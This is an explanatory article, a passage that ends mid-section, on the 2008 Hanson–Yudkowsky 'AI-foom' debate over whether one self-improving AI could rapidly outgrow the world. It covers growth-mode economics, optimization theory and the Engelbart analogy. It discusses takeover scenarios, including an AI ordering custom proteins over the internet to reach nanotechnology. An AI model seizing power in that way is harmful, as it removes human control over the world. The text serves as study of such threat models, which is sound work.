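# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on a local intelligence explosion: what was claimed, how it was framed and how it was misread

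## The exchange, the participants and the claim in dispute

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, or AI-foom debate, was a 2008 argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether one artificial intelligence could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. It drew on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine capability that occurs because smarter machines are better at making machines smarter. The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed the idea in the 1960s, and the debate informally used the word "foom" for it. Both men thought that machines could bring very fast growth. They disagreed mainly over whether the rise would be local, occurring inside a single system or project that pulls far ahead of everyone else, or would spread across the world economy. They agreed on much of the rest, but they often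 answered different versions of the question and never settled it.

### Two men and a shared blog

The main record of the debate is an ebook of the posts, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). It lists Hanson as an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and Yudkowsky as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute in 2008. Hanson also held a post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIT IDE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's digital-economy initiative, lists his master's degrees in physics and philosophy and his doctorate in social science, and Hanson says he also spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet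 Goblins*. His subject was "Friendly AI", the problem of building an AI whose goals are good for people.

They wrote on the same blog, Overcoming Bias, which dealt with systematic errors in human judgement. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice of the blog's launch that November, lists both men and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the founders and places the blog under the Oxford institute. It remained a group blog until the forum LessWrong was founded in 2009, according to Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*. Its theme made a lasting disagreement between its two main writers awkward. Both accepted an argument that honest reasoners who share what they know should end up agreeing. In the middle of the debate, Yudkowsky remarked that they both knew "that disagreement is not allowed" and disagreed anyway.

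### How the exchange ran

The argument predates the blog, appearing in a 1998 thread on the Extropians mailing list, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. One writer objected that history shows sharp changes in growth rates and gives little support to "AI gods in a few weeks". Another replied that a self-enhancing AI would not behave like anything in history.

The 2008 round began in June, when the magazine IEEE Spectrum published Hanson's article "Economics of the Singularity". "Singularity" was then the common word for a break in history caused by machine intelligence, but Hanson used it for any sudden jump to much faster growth. The printed article made a stronger claim than Hanson wanted. It predicted a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, whereas the last draft he submitted had said that one "may" come and that it would be "just as dramatic".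 On 20 June Hanson followed on the blog with "Outside View of the Singularity", which treats machine intelligence as the next in a short series of growth jumps. An outside view is a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out. Yudkowsky answered within a day with a dialogue against stretching such comparisons too far, and on 23 June with "Optimization and the Singularity", a first sketch of his own account.

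Hanson reopened the subject on 12 November with "Fund UberTool?", a parable about a company that keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to make better tools, and plans to expand openly only when it can dominate most industries. The next posts discussed Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse in 1968 and had pursued something close to that plan without displacing anyone. Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should be able to take over the world if such a company could not.

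Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote close to fifty posts between 12 November and 15 December. On 18 November each posted an opening statement, Hanson's titled "Setting the Stage" and Yudkowsky's "The Weak Inside View", his name for reasoning about causes to reach loose, qualitative conclusions where the support is lopsided. On 22 November, in "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson described the scenario he favoured, in which growth takes off through emulations, or ems, which are software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think as that person does. Three guest posts took up that scenario, so the guests challenged Hanson's picture more than Yudkowsky's. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, wrote "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" and "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", and the economist James Miller wrote "Billion Dollar Bots".

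Yudkowsky did not state the claim explicitly until 1 December, about two weeks after the opening statements. The titles of the closing posts, Hanson's "What Core Argument?" and Yudkowsky's "What I Think, If Not Why" (11 December), suggest that the two were still far from addressing a common question. They debated again, live, in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. By the count in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011), the vote went from 45–40 for Yudkowsky to 33–32 for Hanson. MIRI published the ebook in 2013.

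### The claim and its parts

In the post of 1 December, Yudkowsky wrote that at some point in the development of AI "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Foom" meant a system far smarter than anything else around, able to deliver in a short time advances that would take humans decades. Yudkowsky thought these would probably include full molecular nanotechnology, which means building things molecule by molecule. The AI might achieve this by ordering custom proteins over the internet with a three-day turnaround. He said he did not mean a little Einstein with no means of acting on the world.

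That statement and Hanson's restatements of it contain five assertions that a person could accept or reject one at a time.

Yudkowsky observed in the same passage that most critics attack the "fast" part, whereas Hanson had attacked the "local" part. That is roughly right, since Hanson also expected drastic change. His reading of past growth led him to expect a transition that would take "a few years at most" and leave an economy doubling every week to every month. This is still slower than a transition of a few weeks, so some disagreement about speed remains.

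*How local.* Here the opposition is direct. Yudkowsky expected one system to leave everyone else behind, and Hanson thought this very unlikely.

Hanson's versions of the claim include a lack of warning, which the sentence of 1 December does not mention. "Setting the Stage" describes the system as changing "suddenly and without warning". Some years later, in *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson described the claim as being that a cheap, unnoticed machine of low initial ability, a "small project machine in a basement", could take over the world after something like a weekend. The weekend is consistent with "weeks or hours", but the cheapness and obscurity are additions. A large and closely watched project could also produce a fast, local rise, so refuting the basement version would not refute the statement of 1 December.

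The two candidate routes were emulation and what Hanson called hand-coded AI, meaning AI that people design instead of copying it from a brain. The label was confusing even then, and one reader asked under Hanson's post whether it meant something like Cyc, whose staff typed in common-sense facts one by one. It is also an odd name for a system that learns most of what it knows.

The phrase "at some point" sets no date, but Hanson treated an early date as part of what Yudkowsky had to prove. On 18 November, Hanson asked for the analysis suggesting that hand-coded AI would appear "in the next few decades".

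One part of the claim can be true without the others. Hanson's em scenario is fast without being local in Yudkowsky's sense. Hanson also told a reader that a single mind eventually becoming dominant was a different claim from one suddenly doing so, and that he thought the eventual case much more likely. Similarly, an argument against an early date for the machine has no bearing on what happens once it exists.

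### What Hanson thought they agreed on

"Setting the Stage" opens with seven points on which, Hanson wrote, the two "seem to agree":

1. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and is well worth thinking about now.
2. Two approaches are feasible: direct hand-coding, which would need a few big insights and many little ones, and emulation of real human brains.
3. Machine intelligence will more likely than not arrive within a century, even if progress so far does not strongly suggest the next few decades.
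4. Many people say silly things on the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.
5. Mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies.
6. Long-term historical trends are suggestive of the future, but not strongly so.
7. Some people should be working on how to make machine intelligence friendly.

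Yudkowsky disputes none of these in his reply in the ebook. He objects only that Hanson gives him too much credit, since the idea of an intelligence explosion was Good's. But his silence is weak evidence that he agreed, and some of the wording allows different readings. Two people can both call trends suggestive "but not strongly so" and still give the same trend very different weights, which is more or less what happened.

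Hanson then named two differences between their views. The modest one was over whether hand-coding or emulation would succeed first. He accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that hand-coding was many decades from success, while reasonable projections put emulation about two to six decades away, so he guessed that emulation would come first. Yudkowsky thought direct coding was more likely to. The large difference was over the chance that a single hand-coded system would suddenly go "from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put it at less than 1%, and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". He thought they differed on both points because he trusted concepts from the study of economic growth, while Yudkowsky trusted concepts that he had largely worked out for himself.

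The 10% was Hanson's guess at Yudkowsky's estimate, and it was much too low. In the comments under the original post, some readers wondered whether the difference between 1% and 10% was worth debating. Yudkowsky answered that his figure for the next century was above 70%. Hanson replied that, since his own figure was under 1%, the disagreement was "indeed substantial".

Even these two numbers do not measure quite the same thing. Asked whether his figures assumed that hand-coded AI gets built at all, Hanson said that he had conditional probabilities in mind. Yudkowsky's figure was for the event happening by 2108, which also requires that somebody build the AI by then. If the event is a hand-coded foom, then

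P(foom by 2108) = P(hand-coded AI by 2108) × P(foom by 2108, given hand-coded AI by then).

The first factor on the right cannot exceed 1, so if the product is above 0.7, the second factor must be too. Converting Yudkowsky's number to the same basis as Hanson's therefore cannot narrow the gap. The one remaining uncertainty is that Hanson, in his reply, called the event a "friendliness-needing event", which might cover more than a sudden takeoff by one machine. Unless Yudkowsky meant something much broader, the two estimates differ by a factor of at least seventy.

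### Three kinds of dispute and two tests

In a *claim dispute*, one side asserts what the other denies. For example, two neighbours may disagree about whether the last bus leaves at eleven, which they can settle by checking the timetable. In a *framing dispute*, the parties may agree on every fact but differ over which comparison, measure or category to use. Two supporters who know all their team's results can still disagree about whether it had a good season if one compares the results with last year's and the other with those of the richest club in the league. In a *verbal dispute*, the parties use one word in two senses. Two friends may argue over whether a dinner is "next Friday" even though both know it is on the 14th.

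In the 2011 paper "Verbal Disputes", the philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing whether a dispute is merely verbal by banning the contested word and making the parties state their disagreement without it. The friends have nothing left to argue about once they give the date, but the neighbours still disagree when they drop the word "last" and talk about buses after eleven. If both sides accept all the restated sentences and still draw opposite conclusions, they are probably disagreeing about framing.

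A second test is whether each side accepts the other's paraphrase. This is much less strict than the "ideological Turing test" proposed in 2011 by the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, which a person passes by stating an opponent's view so well that its real supporters cannot tell that the person isn't one of them. Hanson applied the less strict test to himself in the post "AI Go Foom", where he summarized Yudkowsky's argument and asked whether the summary was close enough to be worth answering. Yudkowsky responded with a different formulation. Such a refusal should be treated with some caution as evidence of a misreading, since people also reject fair summaries that leave out a favourite point.

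The first test, which removes the word "foom" from the claim, shows that this was at least in part a claim dispute. The question becomes how likely it is that one designed system, once somebody can build it, would go in a short time from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson puts the probability below 1%, while Yudkowsky's figure implies more than 70%.

### The ebook as evidence

Most people now read the debate in the ebook, which is convenient and mostly faithful, but close questions of wording and order should be checked against the original posts. According to its foreword, the ebook makes "minor updates, corrections, and additional citations". The only comments it includes are a selection of the authors' own. It omits the exchange about 70%, so a reader who relies on the book alone is left with Hanson's "over 10%".

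The editors also replaced "Singularity" in the title of the June post. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists the post under its original title, "Optimization and the Singularity"; the ebook calls it "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". The ebook keeps the word elsewhere. Its notes still cite Hanson's "Outside View of the Singularity", and its text includes Yudkowsky's complaint that using "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI alike nearly assumes Hanson's conclusion. With the post retitled, a reader can easily miss how much of the quarrel concerned the word.

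The ebook also misdates one post and prints two others out of chronological order. "AI Go Foom" appeared on 19 November, but the ebook dates it 10 November, even though it opens by quoting "Setting the Stage", which Hanson published on the 18th, and complains that the passage drew no response. The next chapter, placed as if it were a reply, is a post Yudkowsky had written five months earlier, on 23 June. "Is the City-ularity Near?", in which Hanson compares the redesign of minds with the redesign of cities, sits between two posts of 1 December 2008, but he wrote it in February 2010, so Yudkowsky could not have been answering it in anything he wrote in the winter of 2008–09.

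## Two accounts of why growth speeds up

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about the chance of a sudden takeover by one machine, largely because they had different theories of why growth speeds up. Hanson looked at how much people, and animals before them, produced or sustained, and at the rare moments when that total began to double much faster. Yudkowsky looked at the processes that produce new designs and asked what would happen once such a process could redesign itself.

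### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson began with diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a large improvement to one part makes the whole tractor only slightly better. Most gains are small, and most come from people who build and use things, not from research laboratories. A system with many parts should therefore improve smoothly, and the world economy, which has the most parts, should improve most smoothly. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy can try out more ideas, which speeds it up. Over long periods these effects have together produced a fairly steady doubling time, and Hanson calls such a period a growth mode.

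In his June 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson counted very few of these modes, each far faster than the one before. The table lists them, with figures for animal brains taken from his paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998).

| Era | Start | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up on the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
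| Animal brains | about 550 million years ago | size of the largest brains | 34 million years | – | 16 |
| Hunting | about 2 million years ago | human population | 230,000 years | about 150 times | 9 |
| Farming | about 10,000 years ago | world output | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 200 years ago | world output | 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson called the earliest part of the series very speculative. It uses brain size, which is not a measure of economic output, because that seemed to be what was growing before there were people.

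The move from hunting to farming shows how the numbers work. Over about 2 million years the human population grew from roughly 10,000 to 4 million, a factor of 400. Since 2^8.6 is about 400, that makes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. Farmers then doubled their numbers every 900 years, and 230,000 ÷ 900 is about 256, hence the speed-up of 250 times. In yearly terms, growth rose from about 0.0003% to about 0.08%, which no farmer would have noticed. (The seven doublings for farming run from around 4900 BC, when farming came to dominate world output. Counting from the first farmers would give about eleven.)

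Each switch also took less than one doubling time of the old economy. Farming took over in a few thousand years and industry in a few hundred.

### The forecast of a week to a month

If the next transition resembles the last two, growth will speed up by another factor of 60 to 250. Hanson concluded that the world economy would then double every week to every month. The figures in the IEEE Spectrum article do not quite give that result: fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks. The missing step is in the older paper, where Hanson fitted a curve to two million years of estimated world output. The curve combines an old and a new mode by the formula

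C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where x is the output of the old mode, y is that of the new one, and a sets how abruptly one gives way to the other. With a = 1 the two simply add up. With a very large, the total follows whichever is bigger, so the switch is sudden, and with a close to zero the switch drags on. The best fit makes the change to farming sharp (a = 2.4) and the change to industry extremely gradual (a = 0.094), so gradual that industry comes to dominate only in 2020. On this reading the 15-year doubling time belongs to an economy still in the middle of its transition. The industrial mode's own doubling time is 6.3 years. The model also puts the three earlier speed-ups at roughly 150 to 240 times, and dividing 6.3 years by them gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

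The estimate of "a week to a month" depends on the curve Hanson preferred. He also tried adding up four exponentials, which fitted the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7%) and put the next doubling time anywhere between 18 days and four years. Even doubling in four years would be much faster than growth today. When he refitted both curves using only the data up to 1900, the four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the true figure of 37, while his preferred curve predicted 22-fold. The preferred curve's estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, but it put the transition forty years too late, and Hanson concluded that such models are better at predicting growth rates than dates.

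The timing of the next transition is less certain. If the industrial era lasts for seven to nine doublings, as the farming and hunting eras did, the transition is already overdue. If it lasts for sixteen, as the era of animal brains did, Hanson expected the transition by about 2075. Even if the transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

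Hanson did not treat the series as a law. On 18 November Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if it failed to continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between one quarter and one half, which made the series at best a three-to-one favourite to continue. He expressed this chance as "one or two bits of surprise". An event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a coin landing heads carries one bit and two heads in a row carry two.

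### Why machines might be the next mode

Nothing in the forecast so far depends on AI. Hanson told Yudkowsky in June that the estimate was unconditional, meaning it covered whatever the next big innovation turned out to be. He was also mostly agnostic about what had caused the earlier transitions. He guessed that farming arose because people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He suspected that industry arose from networks of specialists who shared knowledge as scientists do, which became possible only once the economy was large and dense enough. According to the older paper, the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. A small, fast-growing sector may therefore have been setting the later pace of the whole economy long before anyone could see it in the totals.

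Hanson arrived at machine intelligence by elimination. Because of diminishing returns, a change in one small sector cannot multiply growth across the whole economy. Hanson thought that even radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of American output. Wages, by contrast, account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace human workers would affect nearly everything.

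Such machines would raise the growth rate in several ways. A factory can produce a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can produce a human one. The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so the workforce would keep getting cheaper. As more of the economy came to consist of computers, more people and machines would work on improving them. Machines would have these effects if they could do most important mental tasks as well as people do, even if they were no smarter than people and were not getting smarter. Emulations would meet that condition by construction.

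Hanson later restated the series in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* as at least four events in which a huge amount of "meta-innovation", meaning change in the rate of innovation itself, arrived all at once. The first was the start of natural selection. In the same post, Hanson was sceptical of scenarios in which progress in any one technology comes in big lumps. This is consistent with accepting enormous jumps in the growth of the whole world, because on Hanson's account a few rare changes have altered how fast everything improves, and apart from those, progress in any field is the sum of many small steps by many people.

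### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson uses the UberTool parable to ask whether a jump of that kind could happen inside one company. He says one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Aid can run in a circle, where A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. When the circles are short and the aid is strong, all the tools in them can improve very quickly, and Hanson calls this a storm of mutual improvement. These storms usually run out, and by his count no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

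The founders of UberTool Corp think they have found the next one, and they plan to keep it to themselves apart from selling a few minor patents. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied that the company would need something on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains, and that an advance on the scale of farming would not be enough. He also said he would distrust an UberTool whose managers still talked about return on investment, since people who believed in the plan would not act that way.

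Engelbart's team was the nearest real case that Hanson knew of. In a 1962 paper, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help their makers build better tools. He chose the computer, the most powerful invention of the century, while it was new, foresaw in some detail what computer tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. The team's 1968 demonstration included the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Its ideas spread widely, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

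Hanson thought that a useful tool needs a few key insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who make and use it. A small team working in private cuts itself off from most of those. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and he doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software.

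The case is a limited test of the plan because it is a single failure, and Engelbart was not trying to outgrow the world or keep the tools secret. It does show that good tools for making tools need not lead to a runaway advantage, even when the people who have them understand their importance. Yudkowsky accepted this but explained it differently, and his explanation depends on his own theory.

### Optimization and the protected meta level

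Yudkowsky's central idea in the post of 23 June 2008 is the optimization process, which he describes as anything that can hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Suppose someone takes a car apart and puts the pieces together at random. Almost none of the possible arrangements would move, and far fewer would carry a passenger as well as the original car. A process that reliably produces cars is powerful because random assembly would almost never match it. Yudkowsky measures this power in bits, the same unit Hanson uses for surprise. A result that turns up about once in a trillion random tries takes forty bits of optimization, since 2^40 is roughly a trillion. An optimization process can work without anyone wanting the result, as in natural selection, where outcomes are ranked by how well organisms reproduce.

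Before life began, there was no search of this kind. A star that burned longer than others did not make the next star burn longer. The first molecule that copied itself changed this because some of its copies contained errors, some of those copies were better at copying themselves, and the search continued from them. Yudkowsky regards this as the first great break in history. Hanson agreed with the description and could not imagine that Yudkowsky expected him to disagree.

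Brains also optimize, but for most of their history the effects did not accumulate. A beaver can build a dam but cannot work out how to build a beehive, and whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. Humans can design almost anything, and through speech and writing they build on one another's designs. They are also much faster than natural selection, which takes millions of years to produce a complex new design. A programmer can build a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

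Yudkowsky then separates the object level, the things that get better, from the meta level, the process that makes them better. In biology before humans, the object level contains cats and butterflies, and the meta level is the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. The cycle hardly changed even as animals changed enormously, because genes do not usually alter how natural selection works. Sex is the standard exception, since it added the mixing of two parents' genes to the cycle.

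Human history has the same structure. Each scientific discovery makes others possible, but the brains that make the discoveries have the same parts as those of the first farmers. Writing and the scientific method come closest to an exception because they change how people think. Their effect is still shallow compared with the brain's contribution. Nobody has found training that turns an arbitrary student into Einstein, and telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve very little. Yudkowsky calls the brain, and natural selection before it, a "protected" level, like a background program that the other programs on the machine cannot rewrite.

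An AI that understood its own design and could change it would have no protected level of that kind. Its machine code would stay fixed at first, and the laws of physics always would, but neither does any optimizing. Throughout the history of life, a nearly constant process has produced designs at an accelerating rate, because good designs make other good designs easier to reach. In the AI, the process itself would also accelerate, because its products would include improvements to itself. Yudkowsky describes this as taking the graph of "optimization in" against "optimized products out" and folding it in on itself. He therefore thought Hanson was extending the wrong graph, since extending a plot of output against time means assuming that the process behind the output stays the same.

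A weak self-modifying program would still not take off, because it would gain nothing from changing itself, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from being able to rewrite its own brain. Hanson raised nearly the same point as an objection, writing that the ability to change one's own meta level need not bring the wisdom to change it usefully. Both men accepted that self-modification helps only above some threshold of competence. They disagreed about whether a machine was likely to cross that threshold with a large and sudden effect, and neither could measure where it lay.

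Yudkowsky also addressed the worry that each equal step in intelligence might require exponentially more rewriting. He answered that natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to the human line and had not taken exponentially longer over each step. That is evidence about the development from ape-like ancestors to humans. It is weaker evidence about improvement beyond the human level, and it comes from selection rather than from a mind editing itself.

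### Slope, resources and efficiency

On 21 November, Yudkowsky divided the speed of optimization at any moment into three factors. *Slope* is how good the nearby alternatives are and how easily a search can find them, so "low-hanging fruit" means a high slope. *Resources* are what the search has to work with, such as a program's computing power or the number of animals in a population. *Efficiency* is how much search a given amount of resources yields, which depends on how the optimizer works.

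Adding resources does not always help much. If a population is too small for every useful mutation to occur in each generation, those mutations will occur sooner in a larger one. Yudkowsky guessed that, under simple assumptions, the speed of evolution would rise with the logarithm of the population until the population was large enough for every nearby mutation to occur. On that guess, a million animals would evolve only twice as fast as a thousand, since the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand.

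These terms let Yudkowsky redescribe the events in Hanson's series and some older ones. Cells raised the slope by keeping the products of a set of genes inside one boundary, so that the genes benefited from what they produced, and by making possible designs based on a division of labour. Animals with many specialized cells raised it again. Sex changed the efficiency of the search. Farming mainly added resources by supporting perhaps a hundred times as many people, and its surpluses allowed some of them to specialize.

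The boundaries between the categories are unclear. Yudkowsky admitted that whether cells count as a change at the meta level seemed "a matter of taste", and on reaching DNA he joked that the abstractions were already breaking down. This matters because the argument's main claim is that change at the meta level differs from everything else.

In June, Hanson had tried to make the account testable. He took it to mean that the biggest jumps in growth should follow changes at the meta level, such as cells and sex in biology or writing and science in human history. He named this view "meta-level determinism". The evidence did not fit well. Of five major events in the fossil record between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago, he thought perhaps two involved such a change. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little for crops. Scientific thinking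 had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

Yudkowsky replied that his view had never been that simple. He said that a change at the object level can be huge if it opens up a rich new region of designs, and that growth can accelerate without any change at the meta level. Meta-level changes are also rare in nature, however powerful they are, because selection favours a trait only if it helps within a generation or two. It does not favour a mutation for speeding up evolution over the next thousand generations. His actual claim was that if growth has been this fast without an optimizer that redesigns itself, adding one should make it much faster.

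The two men were also measuring different things. Hanson tracked population and resource use, while Yudkowsky wanted to measure how fast new designs replace old ones. These measures can move in opposite directions. Yudkowsky imagined a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy a day and hunts 20% better. It will displace the old kind, but if the supply of rabbits is fixed, the wolf population will fall to about 91 for every 100 before (100 ÷ 1.1).

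The example is fair, but it also creates a problem for Yudkowsky. If better optimization need not show up in population, output or fossils, there are few ways to check a theory of optimization against history. Hanson said that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data behind them. Yudkowsky replied that how much data he needed depended on the question. He would need a close fit to predict a doubling time, but not to ask whether the outcome was likely to fall in the narrow range that gives a smooth, gradual takeoff. That reply works only if the range is narrow, which was part of what he had to show.

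### Cascades, cycles and insights

If the protected level has hardly changed, something else must explain why progress has come in bursts. On 24 November, Yudkowsky described three things that can make progress jump even when the effort behind it stays constant.

In a *cascade*, one change makes a different change possible, which leads to another. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet their abilities differ greatly. Yudkowsky guessed, without claiming authority, that better understanding of other minds led to better understanding of one's own, then to language, then to politics and strong selection for outwitting rivals. Farming also set off a cascade. Settled harvests led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing, while food surpluses and cities led to full-time specialists. Hanson agreed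 that writing was one of the changes that followed farming but thought it historically implausible as the main cause of the higher growth rate. He thought specialization was a better candidate, though not an obvious one.

A *cycle* is a cascade that repeats the same step, with each round's output becoming the next round's input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. At k = 0.9994, one split leads to about 1,700 in total, or 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), before the reaction dies out. At k = 1.0006, the reaction keeps growing. Fermi's pile reached that level on 2 December, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi had calculated that the pile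 would pass k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. A process can therefore be regular from step to step and still behave very differently on either side of a threshold.

Yudkowsky qualified this comparison. Uranium repeats the same reaction, but an AI cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so it must find a new one each time. At best, one could ask in broad terms how many further improvements an average improvement makes possible. The reactor shows that thresholds of this kind exist, but not whether AI research has one or on which side of it a given machine would fall.

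An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky's example is Newton's calculus, which is useful far beyond the motion of planets and lets anyone who learns it solve problems that would otherwise each need separate work. Evolution's nearest equivalent is perhaps the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It can make far more kinds of protein than cells used when it first appeared. Insights can start cascades but do not cycle, because nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful.

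Hanson accepted that insights differ greatly in scope, and thought their scope probably follows something like a power law, with a great many narrow insights and a few very broad ones. On this view, there can be insights as broad as Newton's even though most progress comes from small contributions, which was Hanson's point about Engelbart.

Yudkowsky had written that economists treat new ideas as coming from outside their models, and he invited correction. In the same exchange, Hanson and another commenter pointed him to research on "endogenous growth", which models where innovations come from, and in particular to Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper "Recombinant Growth". Yudkowsky withdrew the remark and said he was reading the work. His list of sources of sudden progress also included recursion and "magic", his term for feats that a smarter mind might manage and a less capable one could not foresee.

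### Yudkowsky's answer on Engelbart

When Yudkowsky first encountered the Engelbart comparison, he did not believe that anyone could take over the world with a mouse. After reading the opening parts of the 1962 paper, he found the idea more reasonable, because Engelbart had wanted computers to make their users more intelligent. On 26 November he explained why he thought the plan could not have worked.

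Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had greatly overestimated how much of thinking is visible. Words and symbols are easy to see and move around on a screen, but most of the work goes on in parts of the brain that people cannot observe in themselves. Suppose struggling with a typewriter makes up only a tenth as much of the labour of writing as Engelbart believed. A word processor that he expected to make writers 20% more productive would then make them only 2% more productive, because it doesn't help them think of a good argument. Engelbart's tools might also have greatly helped someone as able as he was, but they could not give the average user his ability.

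The second problem was that a small company gets nearly all its technology from other people. If it produces only 1% of the progress it relies on, a 50% improvement in its own work adds 0.5% to its overall speed, which in the reactor analogy puts k far below 1. Yudkowsky remarked that companies and universities routinely lose more than 10% of their scientists' potential to obstacles they create themselves, so a 0.5% edge would be too small to notice.

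Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that the relevant quantity was the part of the productivity gain that goes into making still better tools, and that most office work contributes nothing to that.

Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, and their reasons overlap more than either acknowledged. Hanson said that the team lacked thousands of small insights from outside, and Yudkowsky said that it could not replace the outside world's brains with its own tools. Both were describing a shortage of human thought. Yudkowsky thought the shortage would end if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work, whereas Hanson expected even a clever machine to need what others had learned. Which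 of them is right depends on how much of the world's research one project could do itself, and the Engelbart case cannot settle that because no tool of the 1960s could do an engineer's work.

### Explosive growth on both accounts

Hanson expected growth to speed up drastically, though this account may suggest that he expected gradual change. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by a little under 5% a year. One that doubles every month grows by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096, in a year. In the emulation scenario of 22 November, he expected the economy to settle into a new, faster growth rate once copied minds did most of the work. Improvements to those minds would be easy at first and then hard to find, but within a few more years the world might reach a still faster growth mode, or the limits of growth.

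Yudkowsky objected that a doubling time of one month was the wrong number for almost any particular invention, not that it was too wild. A series of drugs that each added five IQ points might bring the doubling time down to about seven years, so a month was far too fast for them. He thought a month was far too slow for an AI that redesigned itself and thought millions of times faster than people. Hanson replied that the two forecasts did not yet obviously conflict, since neither man had claimed that such an AI would be the next big innovation.

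In Hanson's forecast, the output of the whole world economy grows, and many owners, firms and emulations grow along with it. Yudkowsky instead expected the ability of one system to grow while everything around it stayed much the same. He noted that humanity is already in a "foom" relative to the rest of the biosphere, though people do not find their own progress ridiculously fast. He suggested keeping the word for things that move very fast "relative to *you*". By that standard, a world economy that doubles every month is not a foom for a company whose output also doubles every month. If a rival's output doubled every day, however, it would grow about a billion-fold in the thirty days the company took to double once.

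## Abstraction: which past events count as similar

Hanson's forecast depends on treating farming, industry and machine intelligence as events of the same kind. Yudkowsky thought they were not, and the two argued about it in four posts, one a day, from 18 to 21 November 2008. The argument soon turned from history to method, because they had different ideas about how to choose a past event as a guide to something new.

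### Inside and outside views

Yudkowsky's "The Weak Inside View" begins with a conversation in Oxford, in which Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves. The suggestion surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought that his view of optimization should produce numbers. He explained why by sorting forecasting problems according to the method that suits them.

Some problems consist of parts that behave in precisely known ways. Engineers could plot the path of the first moon rocket before its launch, and Yudkowsky called this a *strong inside view*. Other problems, such as predicting when a project will finish, resemble many past cases with similar causes. Planners who picture each step tend to be too optimistic. They do better with an *outside view*, which relies on those past cases, provided they ignore the reasons why this project should go faster.

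The *weak inside view* is for situations where the causes themselves have changed. Past cases may then mislead, and nobody understands the new causes well enough to calculate a result. Yudkowsky thought he could say that things should speed up at some point, but not that a doubling time should fall by half.

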